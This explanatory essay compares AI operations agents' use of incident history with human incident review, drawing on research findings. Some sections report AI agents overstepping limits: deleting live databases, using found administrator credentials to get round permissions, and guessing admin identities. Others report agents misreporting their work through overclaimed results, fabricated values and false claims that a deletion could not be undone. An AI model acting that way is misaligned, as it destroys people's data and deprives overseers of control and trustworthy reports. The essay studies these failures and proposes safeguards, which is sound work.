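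A fair test must let the agent investigate, because two faults that set off the same alert can't be told apart from the alert alone. An agent that recognises causes will look for evidence that distinguishes them before it acts. The researchers must also decide beforehand how specifically to describe a cause.

### What existing tests show

Incident history helps agents handle recurring faults. Li and colleagues' agent handled them in about half the time with its playbooks as without them, but an agent that only matched symptoms might have been just as fast.

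In nine of the novel-fault incidents, a detector suggested playbooks for the wrong cause. The agent rejected them every time, as an agent that recognises causes would. But nine is a small sample. An agent that accepted the wrong playbooks in one incident in five would still reject them in all nine about 13 per cent of the time. When the same model searched full records of its past incidents, it tended to keep an old explanation despite later evidence against it. The same model can therefore behave as if it recognises causes or as if it matches symptoms, depending on its input.

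Evidence is lacking on disguised repeats, in which the same cause produces different symptoms. The recurring faults in that study had new names and values, but the researchers did not deliberately change the symptoms. The nearest evidence comes from outside operations. *Retrieved but not ranked* (2026) tested whether embedding search could find mathematics problems that need the same technique but share no vocabulary. When the disguise was heavy, the right problem never came first, though it appeared further down the list. In records of agents' past tasks, the search did worse than chance when records that mentioned the same objects no longer counted as correct answers.

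Agents also confuse symptoms with causes when they have no incident history. In *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA* (2026), a model often named a fault after its most prominent symptom. Most faults slow a system down or raise its processor use, so these symptoms do little to identify the cause. Even with a tool that ranked likely causes, the model identified disk faults only 4 per cent of the time. In 84 to 95 per cent of the runs where it blamed the wrong component, it had also considered the right one. Wang and colleagues likewise found agents blaming whichever component produced the most noticeable errors.

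Familiarity also makes a difference. *SREGym* (2026), the benchmark from which Li and colleagues made their fault templates, includes both problems from older benchmarks and new kinds of failure. One agent repaired more than 80 per cent of the older problems. But when two interacting components kept a failure going, no agent identified both, although agents reliably found the trigger. The older problems were also simpler, mostly single faults without distracting noise, so familiarity may not be the only reason for the difference.

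An agent that is misled by a decoy might therefore have made the same mistake without any incident history. To find out how the history affected the result, researchers have to test the agent on the same incident without the history.

### How people find precedents

People have similar trouble. The psychologist Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory describes an analogy as a match between relations. *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives* (Khojasteh, Jiang et al., 2026) contrasts this with a surface match, in which the things themselves are alike. A connection limit and a narrow bridge have little in common as objects, but in both cases more traffic arrives than can get through. This is a far analogy, because the relations are the same but the surface is different. Near analogies are easier to spot because they share both.

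In a 1980 study, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked people how to destroy a stomach tumour with radiation without damaging the healthy tissue around it. The participants had already read about a general who divided his army into small groups that converged from several directions. The tumour can be destroyed in the same way, with several weak rays that meet there. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) reports that when participants were told to use the story, all of them solved the problem in one experiment and 76 per cent found at least a partial solution in another. Without that hint, success rates in a further experiment were 35 to 43 per cent. Many people evidently had the story in memory and could have used it, but didn't think of it.

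A hint is not always enough to help people apply a known solution to a new problem. In 1991 Laura Novick and Holyoak gave students a worked mathematics problem and then a second one that needed the same procedure. Few could apply the procedure to the second problem, even when the researchers told them which numbers in the two problems corresponded.

Expertise seems to help people recognise the principle behind a problem. In 1981 Michelene Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser asked people to sort physics problems by how they would solve them. Novices put inclined-plane problems in one group and pulley problems in another, while experts sorted by principle, such as conservation of energy. Similarly, an experienced engineer might classify an outage as "a limit below demand", while a new engineer might classify it as "database".

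The physics study had only eight novices, and its categories did not separate experts from novices perfectly. *Assessing Expertise in Introductory Physics Using Categorization Task* (2016) notes that a quarter of the experts also used "springs" as a category. According to *An empirical approach to interpreting card-sorting data* (2012), a later researcher could tell experts from novices by their categories only when the problems had been designed to bring out the difference. Real outages aren't designed that way, so even expert engineers may sort them less neatly.

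It is therefore fairer to compare agents with engineers who have the same archive, tools and few minutes than with an ideal cause recogniser. Engineers also fall for decoys, as Cloudflare's did when they suspected an attack. Nobody seems to have tested engineers and agents on the same set of decoys and disguised repeats, so it is unknown which would do better.

### Can language models reason by analogy?

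Language models can now solve some analogies that earlier critics thought they could not. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people on several kinds of analogy problem. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell replied that the model might have learned the patterns from similar problems in its training data. When they rearranged the alphabet in letter puzzles, GPT-3 and GPT-4 became much less accurate, while people did about as well as before. Webb's team answered in 2025 that models did better on such puzzles when they could run code to count.

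Newer results favour the best models. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave five models puzzles in one scrambled alphabet. If the order begins m, q, a, t, for example, and the rule is to replace the last letter with its successor, then "m q a" becomes "m q t". In the harder version, the rules used letters two places apart. GPT-5.4 solved 97 per cent of these puzzles and GLM-5.3 only 29.5 per cent. People in an earlier study solved 51.5 per cent. A strong model can apply an abstract rule to an unfamiliar order, but we cannot assume that language models in general can.

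Stories are closer to incidents because they involve causes. *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (Inani, Kabra and colleagues, 2025) used 18 problems written by Gentner and others. In one problem, a headteacher raises his own salary but refuses the teachers a rise, and an angry teacher sets fire to his office. The model has to choose between two stories about a sailor who wants leave. In the first, the captain takes a holiday but keeps the crew on board, and the sailor blows up the captain's cabin in revenge. In the second, the sailor attacks the cabin out of impatience, before the captain announces his holiday. The characters and events are nearly the same, so the model has to use the order of cause and effect to choose correctly.

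People chose correctly 85 per cent of the time, GPT-4o 82 per cent and the larger of two Llama 3.1 models 85 per cent. Both models scored above 88 per cent when they first wrote themselves hints about what to look for. But the models and people mostly struggled with different problems, so similar scores need not mean similar reasoning. Embeddings from BERT, an older model, favoured the right story in 78 per cent of the problems, but often by a tiny margin.

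The test Khojasteh and colleagues used comes closest to the two-by-two grid. It separately varies whether the right story and the wrong story look like the original. In the hardest questions, the right story looks different and the wrong one looks similar, like a disguised repeat beside a decoy. Qwen3-8B, a small model, chose correctly 79 per cent of the time when the right story looked similar to the original and 42 per cent when it did not, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

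A method that matched the stories' events by cosine similarity scored only 24 per cent when the right story looked different, so surface details were misleading it. The researchers then had the model describe each event in more general terms, so that "Johnny had too many projects" became "tasks workload". This removed most of the misleading effect and raised the score to 46 per cent, but that was still no better than guessing. A company could try the same thing by storing a general description of each cause beside the symptoms.

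Analogies between very different domains may still be harder for models than for people. In *ARCANA*, Chen, Wang and Wang (2026) found that people reliably solved puzzles that link everyday objects and physical events to changes in a grid, while a range of language models did clearly worse. An older study, *Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?* (2025), gave people and GPT-4 problems to solve and a choice of earlier stories to draw on, without a hint. People were better at picking and using the right story, though both struggled.

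Most of these tests give the model both halves of the analogy. An operations agent must first find the old incident, usually with a much simpler program.

### Finding the wrong precedent and failing to reject it

An agent can make two kinds of error with incident history, and they look the same to an outside observer. In a retrieval error, the search returns the wrong incident or misses the right one. In an application error, the agent misuses the history it has, for example by failing to reject a decoy.

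*Keep It InMind* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) separated these errors in tests of personal assistants. For example, a user mentions a tree nut allergy and, many conversations later, asks for a macaron recipe. Macarons contain almond flour, but the two messages have no words or topic in common. When the researchers put the needed fact in the input, GPT-5-mini used it correctly in 84 per cent of 125 such tasks. When six memory systems had to find the fact themselves, none managed more than 14.4 per cent, although they could recall up to 100 per cent of the facts if asked directly. Similarly, people in the radiation experiment could use the general's story once someone pointed it out.

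If $r$ is the chance that the search finds the needed record and $a$ is the chance that the agent uses it properly once it has it, then the chance that the record helps is roughly

$$P(\text{help}) = r \times a$$

For a system called A-Mem, $r$ was 0.12. With $a$ at 0.84, the formula gives 10 per cent, and the measured result was 9.6. A perfect reasoner would have raised this only to 12 per cent, while a perfect search would have raised it to 84. (Some systems scored above the formula's prediction, presumably because a cautious answer can be right by luck.)

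Li, Du and colleagues discarded tasks in which the fact resembled the question, so their results show how badly search handles cases without that resemblance, not how often those cases arise. An operations agent also has an advantage over these assistants because it can search again using what it finds in the failing system. But keeping every fact permanently in the input, which brought the assistants up to 69 per cent, would not work for a company with thousands of postmortems.

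The risk of harm depends on the chance that the search returns a misleading record and the chance that the agent fails to reject it. *MemGuard* (2026) describes an agent that updated orders on a shop's administration page. Its memory contained the advice to search by customer name and edit the first row. That advice had already failed once, because the page sorted orders by when they were last updated. An agent with an ordinary memory retrieved the advice for a similar task and edited the wrong order. The proposed system marks such advice as doubtful and adds an instruction to check the order's identifier before editing.

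The agent can notice contrary evidence and still follow its memory. In one case in *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), an assistant acknowledged that an option called Boreal had better numbers than its rival, Atlas, but still recommended Atlas. Better search would not have helped, because the assistant already had the contrary evidence.

Both errors appeared in the tests by Li and colleagues. Similarity search returned irrelevant playbooks, which was a retrieval error, and holding on to an old record's explanation was an application error.

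### What happens when coding agents remember

The fullest evidence on application errors comes from coding agents, which change a program's source code to fix bugs or add features. *MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether memories of earlier tasks on the same software helped an agent with later ones. A coding agent can rerun its tests and undo a bad change before anyone uses the program, so its mistakes do less harm than those of an agent that repairs a live service.

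The researchers graded each earlier task as strongly related, weakly related or unrelated to the later one, based on whether it would help with the later task rather than whether it looked similar. A language model proposed the grades, and three experienced engineers checked them all and kept 88 per cent. The strongly related tasks included disguised repeats, which had different symptoms but the same underlying cause. The unrelated tasks included some that changed the same file for a different purpose, much like decoys. The published comparisons use whole histories that mix these kinds of task, so they don't give a separate score for each.

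The agent, Claude Code with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, worked through the earlier tasks in order while one of five memory systems stored what it learned. The researchers then froze the memory and let the agent attempt the later task three times. They excluded earlier tasks that gave away the solution and blocked searches for published fixes. With searches blocked, the agent's success rate without memory fell from 93 to 73 per cent.

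They measured two effects. Rescue is how often the agent fails without memory and succeeds with it, and harm is the reverse. If the agent solves task $i$ in $k_i$ of three attempts without memory and in $m_i$ of three with it, then over $N$ tasks

$$\text{Rescue} = \frac{1}{9N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(3-k_i)\,m_i \qquad \text{Harm} = \frac{1}{9N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}k_i\,(3-m_i)$$

The nine comparisons pair each of the three attempts without memory with each of the three attempts with memory. The table shows percentages averaged over the five memory systems. The agent had failed each of the 133 hard tasks at least twice in three earlier attempts without memory, and had solved each of the 50 easy tasks at least twice.

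| Tasks | Memory of | Rescue | Harm | Solved with memory | Solved without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Related tasks | 11.7 | 7.1 | 39.9 | 35.3 |
| Hard | Related and unrelated tasks | 11.5 | 8.0 | 38.8 | 35.3 |
| Hard | A longer project history | 11.7 | 7.0 | 40.0 | 35.3 |
| Easy | Related tasks | 3.4 | 2.5 | 94.9 | 94.0 |
| Easy | Related and unrelated tasks | 3.2 | 3.7 | 93.5 | 94.0 |
| Easy | A longer project history | 2.6 | 3.2 | 93.3 | 94.0 |

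Both rates include a lot of luck. If an agent solves a task half the time and memory makes no difference, the expected rescue and harm rates are still 25 per cent each. The difference between them is more informative. On the hard tasks it was a gain of about four points, while on the easy tasks the largest average loss was 0.7 points, or about one attempt in 150. Chen and colleagues conclude that unrelated history tends to increase harm, but on the hard tasks harm was no higher with the longer project history than with related tasks alone.

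Their reading of the failed attempts is better evidence that memory causes failures. They took 76 tasks that the agent had solved in all three fresh attempts without memory, and looked for failures in which a memory had visibly shaped the wrong decision. They found 115. If that covers every memory system, history and attempt, it is about 3 per cent of some 3,400 attempts. The failures fell into four overlapping types, which the online shop can illustrate:

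- **Compatibility mismatch.** The agent relies on a memory whose assumptions don't fit the current task. At the shop, it might use a repair command that the new version of the database no longer accepts.
- **Misapplied transfer.** The agent applies an old solution to the wrong component or at the wrong stage. It might raise the database's own limit when the release had lowered the limit in the shop's settings.
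- **Scope expansion.** The agent takes an old solution further than the task needs, for instance by raising the limits of every service.
- **Failure to revise.** The agent keeps following the memory despite evidence against it. It might go on raising the limit when there are plenty of free connections and the timeouts continue.

Misapplied transfer was the most common type of failure with every kind of history, especially when the history included unrelated tasks. Often the agent had already found the right files but still copied the wrong solution. Compatibility mismatch was most frequent when all the history was related. Better search would therefore not remove these failures, because even a relevant precedent can rest on an assumption that no longer holds.

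When memory helped, it mostly improved the agent's edits within a file and rarely helped it find the right file. An operations agent might likewise gain more from a postmortem's description of the exact repair than from its account of where the fault was.

Giving the agent the complete records of its earlier work, instead of a memory system, cut its steps by about a third compared with having no memory. On the hard tasks, this took at least two and a half times as much input, and harm was slightly higher than the memory systems' average. The researchers also tested 29 other memory systems, running each once on 150 tasks. Success rates ranged from 46 to 53 per cent, compared with 48 per cent without memory, and most of those differences could be due to chance.

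### Is it reasoning or a lookup table?

An agent that tests a past incident's cause against the live system is reasoning in the ordinary sense. Li and colleagues instructed their agent to work out what else would be true if a suspected cause were correct, then check for it. A lookup table given incident A would return the failing disk without making any such check.

Retrieval can also support reasoning that the record's writer didn't plan for. *Latent learning* (2025) argues that retrieving an experience into a model's input lets the model reason flexibly about it, even if the information was irrelevant to the task at the time. For example, a postmortem about a disk might mention that logins share the shop's database connections, and an agent could use that detail in a different outage.

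Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026) make the opposite case in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*. They compare a memory store to a diary, which helps only when its owner consults it. Using Chi's experiment, they argue that experts have reorganised what they know around principles, whereas an agent with a growing store is still a novice with more to look up, and without the store is only as capable as it was on its first day.

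They also offer a mathematical argument about new combinations. Suppose a store holds a share $s$ of all possible pairs of faults, the agent always gets stored pairs right, and it gets other pairs right with probability $a$ by reasoning from similar examples. Its overall accuracy is then $s + (1-s)\,a$, so to reach a target $t$ above $a$ it needs

$$s \ge \frac{t-a}{1-a}$$

Twenty kinds of fault can form 190 pairs. If the agent gets 60 per cent of unfamiliar pairs right and the target is 90 per cent of all pairs, the store must hold three-quarters of them, or 143. If it gets 85 per cent right, 64 are enough, and at 90 per cent it needs none. A model that learned the rule for combining faults through training might need far fewer examples. So the argument depends on how well the agent already reasons about unfamiliar combinations, as Xu, Dai and Zhang acknowledge. They have not tested the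 argument on a leading model. The calculation also assumes that the agent gets every stored pair right, but real agents do not always get familiar faults right.

The two sides mostly describe different moments. During an incident, the agent can reason about what it has retrieved, but afterwards it keeps only the records. Some designs openly work within this limit. *Incident Memory*, for example, does not try to explain new causes and presents its system as a tool that a more general agent could consult.

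The evidence so far suggests that incident history serves agents more as a lookup table than as a way to recognise causes. Agents can reject a bad precedent because the underlying model tests hypotheses, with or without a store of past incidents. In the tests by Li and colleagues, the store's benefit was speed on familiar faults, and Palcuie's corrections about the cache failure did not stop Claude from making the same kind of mistake elsewhere. General lessons, such as a rule that one measurement is never enough to identify a fault, might change this, but they would have to help with faults unlike those that produced them.

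### Which observations would decide it?

The most useful test would use disguised repeats, which are new incidents with the same cause as an old one but different symptoms. Researchers could give an agent these incidents under three conditions: with no history, with a history it has to search, and with the relevant old incident included in its input. If the agent did well only in the third condition, the problem would be its search. If it failed even then, it could not recognise the shared cause. Researchers should test engineers under the same conditions, because they may also need to be shown the old incident.

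To make decoys, the researchers could alter the record without changing the live system. They might change the stored cause from a connection limit to a failing disk, for example, and see whether the agent's diagnosis changed too. An agent that matches symptoms would blame the disk, while one that recognises causes would check the disk, find it healthy and keep looking. The agent's trajectory would also show whether it checked the disk before or after it attempted a repair.

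To test whether an agent learns anything general from its incident history, researchers should use faults that share only a principle with past incidents. For GitHub's outage, that principle might be that an automatic scaling policy must cover helper processes as well as the main service. If the agent handled a new case better with its history than without it, even when the case involved a different kind of resource in a different system, it would have gained more than a list of old answers. Showing that the model itself has learned nothing requires no experiment, because retrieval does not change its weights.

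The scoring must focus on the cause. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) describes a case in which file uploads failed after someone changed a load balancer's configuration. A model correctly described the failed uploads but blamed a generic fault in a service or database. It still scored well on measures that count words shared with the correct answer, because descriptions of a cause often name the symptom too. On such measures, an agent that only matches symptoms would score almost as well as one that recognises causes.

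The tests would also have to be larger. Researchers would need about 80 incidents in each group they compare to have a good chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60 to 80 per cent, but Li and colleagues' sets had 30.

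## What does human incident review do that retrieval does not?

People who review incidents discover new information and get systems changed, whereas retrieval only returns what earlier reviewers wrote down. An agent that searches old postmortems gets some of the benefit of those reviews but cannot replace them. Agents also have advantages over human reviewers, such as being able to search a company's whole archive.

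| What a good review does | What retrieval supplies |
|---|---|
| Finds out what happened by questioning people | Partly: the written conclusions |
| Corrects what engineers believe about the system | Partly: the agent has the correction only while it is in its input |
| Challenges the accepted explanation | No, though an agent can test an old explanation on the live system |
| Changes designs, staffing and rules | No, unless the agent also has authority to make changes |
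| Makes it safe to admit a mistake | The agent has nothing to fear, but its account may still be wrong |
| Picks up near misses and weak signals | No: without an alert there is usually no search |
| Compares unlike incidents | Rarely: similarity search returns like ones |

### What people learn in the room

SNAFUcatchers' *Winter storm STELLA* reports on a March 2017 meeting in New York, where about twenty people from Etsy, IBM, the stock exchange IEX and Ohio State University compared incidents. Each of the three companies presented a problem that its engineers had contained before it became a full outage.

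In one case, a change meant to set up a single test server caused an automatic update tool to start installing a new version of Apache, a program that serves web pages, on several hundred servers. The new version would not start. The site stayed up because the update tool was broken on a few servers, which kept running the old version. The engineers worked this out in the review. An agent could later find this explanation in the postmortem, but only because somebody had asked why the site survived.

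The companies ran their reviews in broadly similar ways. One or two people collected logs and chat messages and interviewed the main participants. Days or weeks later, five to more than fifty people met for about an hour, filled in technical details and explained what they had been thinking. Participants said they repeatedly learned in these meetings that the system did not work as they had believed. This fits the safety researcher David Woods's "theorem" that as a system becomes more complex, any one person's picture of it rapidly becomes less accurate, so engineers need to compare their pictures.

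Richard Cook, whose work ACM Queue introduced to software engineers in an issue on human performance, drew a line between people and software. People, above the line, don't observe the running system below it directly, so they infer what it is doing from screens and logs. An operations agent can read the same screens and logs, often faster than an engineer. But an engineer's mistaken belief about the system doesn't appear in the telemetry, and reviewers usually discover it by asking the engineer.

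The postmortem document keeps only part of what people discover in a review. Presenters have to leave time for discussion, so they drop many of the paths that responders explored. Companies also don't routinely record what people say face to face during an outage. An engineer who attended the review can use the corrected understanding in next week's design work without searching for anything. An agent can use only what the writer put into the postmortem, and only if a search returns it.

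Hochstein is sceptical of having an agent run the investigation itself, although an agent can assemble logs and chat messages much faster than a person can. In *I am dreading our LLM-written incident report future* (2026), a post on the blog Surfing Complexity, Hochstein argues that a bad diagnosis soon becomes obvious because the service stays down, but nothing comparable exposes a bad incident report. Hochstein adds that language models will not go and talk to the people involved.

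A company could have an agent send questions to everyone who responded to the incident. The agent might get useful answers, especially from people in other time zones. But nobody knows whether engineers would tell it as much as they tell a trusted colleague, or whether it would ask why a few servers had kept working.

### What investigators look for

Investigators also have to decide where to stop tracing causes. After Cloudflare's 2025 outage, they could have stopped at the permissions change, the duplicate rows, the limit of 200 entries, the missing check on the file, or the company's habit of trusting files it had made. Each of these was necessary for the outage.

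Cedergren and Petersen (2011), in *Prerequisites for learning from accident investigations*, compared national accident investigation boards and found that where investigators stop looking for causes is somewhat arbitrary. It depends on how they think accidents happen and on the method they use. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel calls this the "What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find" principle. The causes they find then tend to become the list of things to fix.

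This bias could mislead an agent that relies on the results. Suppose a company has had 100 outages, each of which needed both a faulty release and a missing automatic check. If reviewers named the release in 90 postmortems and the missing check in ten, an agent that searched the archive would seem to have good reason to suspect releases nine times as often as missing checks. But the 90 postmortems share one assumption, so they are not 90 separate pieces of evidence. No experiment has measured this effect on agents, but it is plausible because Li and colleagues found that agents sometimes hold on to an old record's explanation. Postmortems drafted by agents could make the bias worse, since Palcuie found that Claude's drafts tend to blame a single cause.

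Office politics also affects what people write. The reviews that SNAFUcatchers describe concentrated on technical details and rarely covered staffing, deadlines or management. After outages that were very costly or involved a regulator, some reviews were little more than staged readings of vetted statements. The least candid accounts in the archive may therefore be those of the most expensive outages, which are the ones a company would most like its agents to help with.

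Hindsight is harder to remove, because the writer knows how the incident ended. The responders in all three cases had formed, tested and abandoned several explanations. A tidy account gives the right explanation but may leave out the wrong ones that seemed reasonable at the time, and a warning about those could save the next responder an hour. An agent's trajectory is better in this respect because it includes every failed attempt.

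Human reviewers have all these biases too, but at a meeting, someone who was present during the outage can object to the official explanation. An agent reading the document years later can object only if it has other evidence, and the telemetry from the outage has probably expired.

### Authority to change the system

An agent that only restores a service leaves the hazard in place. Most commercial agents are built to restore service. Surfing Complexity's *Lots of AI SRE, no AI incident management* names nine products and describes such tools as focused on diagnosis and mitigation.

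An incident review directs people's attention to a problem, but someone still has to persuade others to fix it. *Strategies for dealing with resistance to recommendations from accident investigations* draws on interviews with 25 Swedish investigators from seven fields. People resisted their recommendations for reasons that included ethics and power, and the investigators had developed ways to overcome this resistance. Retrieval has no equivalent to this persuasion, so a search can return the same weakness after every outage without getting anyone to fix it.

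An incident in April 2026 shows why changing a system's design is more useful than remembering a lesson. A coding agent at the company PocketOS was working on a test system when its login details failed. It found an access key in an unrelated file that allowed far more than the task required. The agent used the key to delete the storage volume that held the company's live database, along with the backups on that volume. The hosting provider recovered the data from its own backups and then changed its software to delay deletions.

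PocketOS could have added a rule to its agent's memory against deleting a volume without asking, but the rule would protect data only when an agent retrieved and followed it. The provider's deletion delay protects all its customers, whether the mistake comes from an agent or a person. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes this case and two similar ones. In all three, the agent's instructions failed to stop it, and the data was recovered from a layer the agent could not reach.

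The researchers also ran 9,468 trials in which small language models worked on databases with hidden hazards, such as a request to clean up test data that sat beside live data. With default settings, agents permanently destroyed protected data in up to 15 per cent of trials on MySQL and SQLite. They did so in none of the 432 trials on Apache Cassandra, because Cassandra takes a snapshot before it empties or deletes a table, a safeguard that works without the agent learning anything. The comparison is a little unfair to MySQL, since the researchers had cleared the log that might have been used to rebuild its data. The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of database, with loss rates ranging from 3.0 to 16.8 per cent across models.

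A good reply is that agents can change systems too. Coding agents already write software, so an operations agent could draft the missing check before the engineers had finished their postmortem. Meta's Diviner already proposes changes to its own procedures, which the procedures' owners approve. Some changes, such as hiring another engineer or moving a deadline, would still need a manager, but an agent could count how many outages had followed a rushed release, which might persuade the manager. Most agents only respond to incidents because that is how companies deploy them, and companies can deploy them differently.

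More authority also lets an agent do more damage, as happened at PocketOS. Restrictions help, but agents sometimes get round them. When Kaya and colleagues limited the agents' permissions, two of the models used an administrator's credential they had come across in a table. One of them did so in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw the credential, mostly to make a change its own account did not allow. A sensible arrangement would let agents propose and test repairs freely but require a person to approve anything that is hard to undo.

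### Who checks the whole system?

Outages often involve several teams' software, and a review can make one person responsible for a problem that no team would otherwise own. Teams of agents need this too. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that agents that behave well alone can behave worse together, largely because each leaves the overall result to the others.

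In the main experiment, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It could not meet both targets, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. In some runs, one agent did all the work. In others, a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents, all using the same model. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases that the finished program caught.

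Teams scored lower than single agents with all five models. The gap was one point for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 59 points for Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested. The table shows how much other arrangements improved on the ordinary team across all five models. Its last column gives the share of that improvement that disappeared when the researchers statistically accounted for three behaviours: testing the complete program on real data, noticing harm, and trying to fix it.

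| Arrangement | Gain in safety score (points) | Share explained by the three behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 6% |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 62% |

The safety lead was one of the eight coding agents. The manager made it responsible for the safety of the finished program and allowed it to change any file. Before dividing the work, the manager wrote the document, which set out the safety requirements. The document seems to have helped in a different way, by making each agent more cautious about its own part.

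Reviews of each agent's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program did not reliably close it either. Shared responsibility seems to work on an aircraft carrier's flight deck, perhaps because the crew know the whole operation, whereas each coding agent started with one piece of the program.

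Srinivasan and colleagues got similar but weaker results when agents built a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. Teams scored 3 to 17 points below single agents. Combining a safety lead with a document was again the most reliable remedy, though an eight-point gap remained for one model. The three behaviours explained less of the difference here. The study tested only Claude models, and none of the tasks involved outages.

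The same thing could plausibly happen during an outage. Several helper agents might each report that their own service was healthy while nobody checked whether customers could log in. Naming one agent to check this, and letting it act on what it finds, would be easy to try. The results also support the argument that agents can do more than respond, since an agent that was responsible for the whole program and able to change it often repaired problems outside its own part.

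### Agents' accounts of their own mistakes

Companies hold blameless reviews because people hide things when they are afraid. SNAFUcatchers observe that many "blameless" reviews do assign blame but don't punish anyone, and that companies find it much harder to avoid punishing people after a costly failure. An agent has no career to lose, so a company can question it as freely after a disaster as after a minor fault.

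The answers may still be wrong. In July 2025 an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. It then told the customer that the deletion could not be reversed, but Replit's rollback feature restored the data.

Coding agents often give wrong accounts of their ordinary work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports that agents had written for real developers and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 per cent. They also examined 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them, and 69 per cent of these overstated what the agent had achieved. One agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy", but the healthy result came from the previous version of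 the software.

Another 7 per cent of the claims presented a possible cause as an established one. In one case, a helper agent suggested that an audio component might not be receiving sound, and the final report gave this as the reason for the silence. If an engineer copied such a claim into a postmortem, every agent that later retrieved the postmortem would get a guess labelled as a cause.

Agents also exaggerate how thoroughly they have looked. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files, such as a billing service's code. The agent left some files unopened in 68 per cent of runs, and in 80 per cent of those it either claimed to have read everything or did not mention the gap. During an outage, a false statement that every service had been checked could lead engineers to spend hours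 looking in the wrong place.

Agents' reports on their own work become less reliable when they fail. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports that, on one benchmark of everyday app tasks, agents designed to announce when they had finished claimed success in 76 per cent of their failures. In the database trials by Kaya and colleagues, at least 20 per cent of the agents that caused damage left no usable account of it, mostly because they ran out of turns before they could report. At least 4 per cent of the reports these agents did write missed or denied the damage.

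An account can mislead without containing a false statement. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, analysed thousands of coding sessions and found that agents' final reports mentioned about one action in eleven. A summary has to leave most things out, but the further an agent had departed from its original plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of what it actually did. People also make their accounts tidier than the events were, which is one reason reviewers compare several people's versions.

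These studies measure different things, and none measures how accurately operations agents describe outages. Still, their combined findings make it unsafe to treat an agent's summary as a record of what happened.

One cause of dishonest reporting is easy to remove. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that in 10 to 25 per cent of cases where a tool failed, agents made up a value or a reason for not giving one. They reported the failure honestly if it was stated in the tool's output, and adding one sentence to their instructions cut dishonest answers by about a factor of ten. Training may be a deeper cause. Smyth and colleagues cite evidence that it can teach models to pursue whatever earns a good grade, including the appearance of success. If so, agents have an incentive to look good, much as an ambitious employee does, and a promise not to punish them would not reduce that incentive.

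An agent's trajectory, the log of its work, gives reviewers a great advantage, because no comparable record exists of everything a human engineer looked at during an incident. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares an agent's claims with this log. It found 87 per cent of the unfaithful claims, and 91 per cent of its alarms were correct. When the researchers simply asked the same model to look for such claims, it found 60 per cent. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that companies keep agents' activity logs, along with documentation of the system and the tools, for investigators to use.

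The log shows what an agent did more reliably than why it did it. Other research has found that the reasoning a model writes down can differ from the process that produced its answer. Allspaw's central question, why the action made sense at the time, may therefore be harder to answer for an agent than for a person. A company can partly make up for this by rerunning the agent on the same incident with one detail changed, which it cannot do with an engineer.

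### Events that trigger no search

An operations agent usually searches its incident history in response to an alert, but many useful warnings come earlier. In the New York cases, the weaknesses had been present for weeks or months before a minor event exposed them.

High-reliability organisations look for such weaknesses while everything still seems to be working. According to Dekker and colleagues, a weak signal is one that has no clear link to danger when people notice it, or that they dismiss as too unlikely to recur. People in the best of these organisations assume that present success makes future success less likely, because it makes people less attentive.

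Agents also have near misses. In one of the database tasks, agents with limited permissions tried to guess an administrator's identity in 127 of 288 trials. The database refused every attempt and no data was lost, so a company that investigates only damage would miss these attempts, though a careful reviewer would want to know about them.

However, an agent does not have to wait for an alert. A company could have it read each day's logs overnight, a task no engineer would keep up for long. The detectors that Li and colleagues built can also run at any time, although they find only known conditions. Deciding which anomalies matter is hard, because large systems fluctuate constantly and most anomalies mean nothing. If engineers recorded the early signs of each outage in its postmortem, an agent could compare new anomalies with those signs to prevent outages.

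### Comparing unlike incidents

Specialist airlines seemed to learn more from varied errors than from similar ones, so AI agents that retrieve only similar incidents may miss some of the more general lessons. The airline study involved no agents, and nobody appears to have tested this inference on them.

The New York meeting gives this claim some support. The three companies used different programming languages and applications and worked under different regulations. Yet engineers responded to each other's incidents with remarks such as "that has happened here", and the group identified six common themes. Inside companies, though, reviewers usually handled one incident at a time and very rarely looked for patterns across several.

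During an outage, close matches are still the sensible place to start, because time is short and the fault may be a repeat. Varied cases are more useful afterwards. At little cost, a company could give an agent the new postmortem and five others, chosen for their different symptoms and causes, and ask which conditions they share. Engineers could then check the agent's answer, such as a habit of trusting internal files, against the original incidents.

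### What agents do better

Few engineers read old postmortems. One participant in New York joked that the company's library was a "write-only memory". An agent can search that library every time an alert goes off. It can also help people read across the whole collection. At Zalando, a dedicated team of experts needed weeks to read just the summaries.

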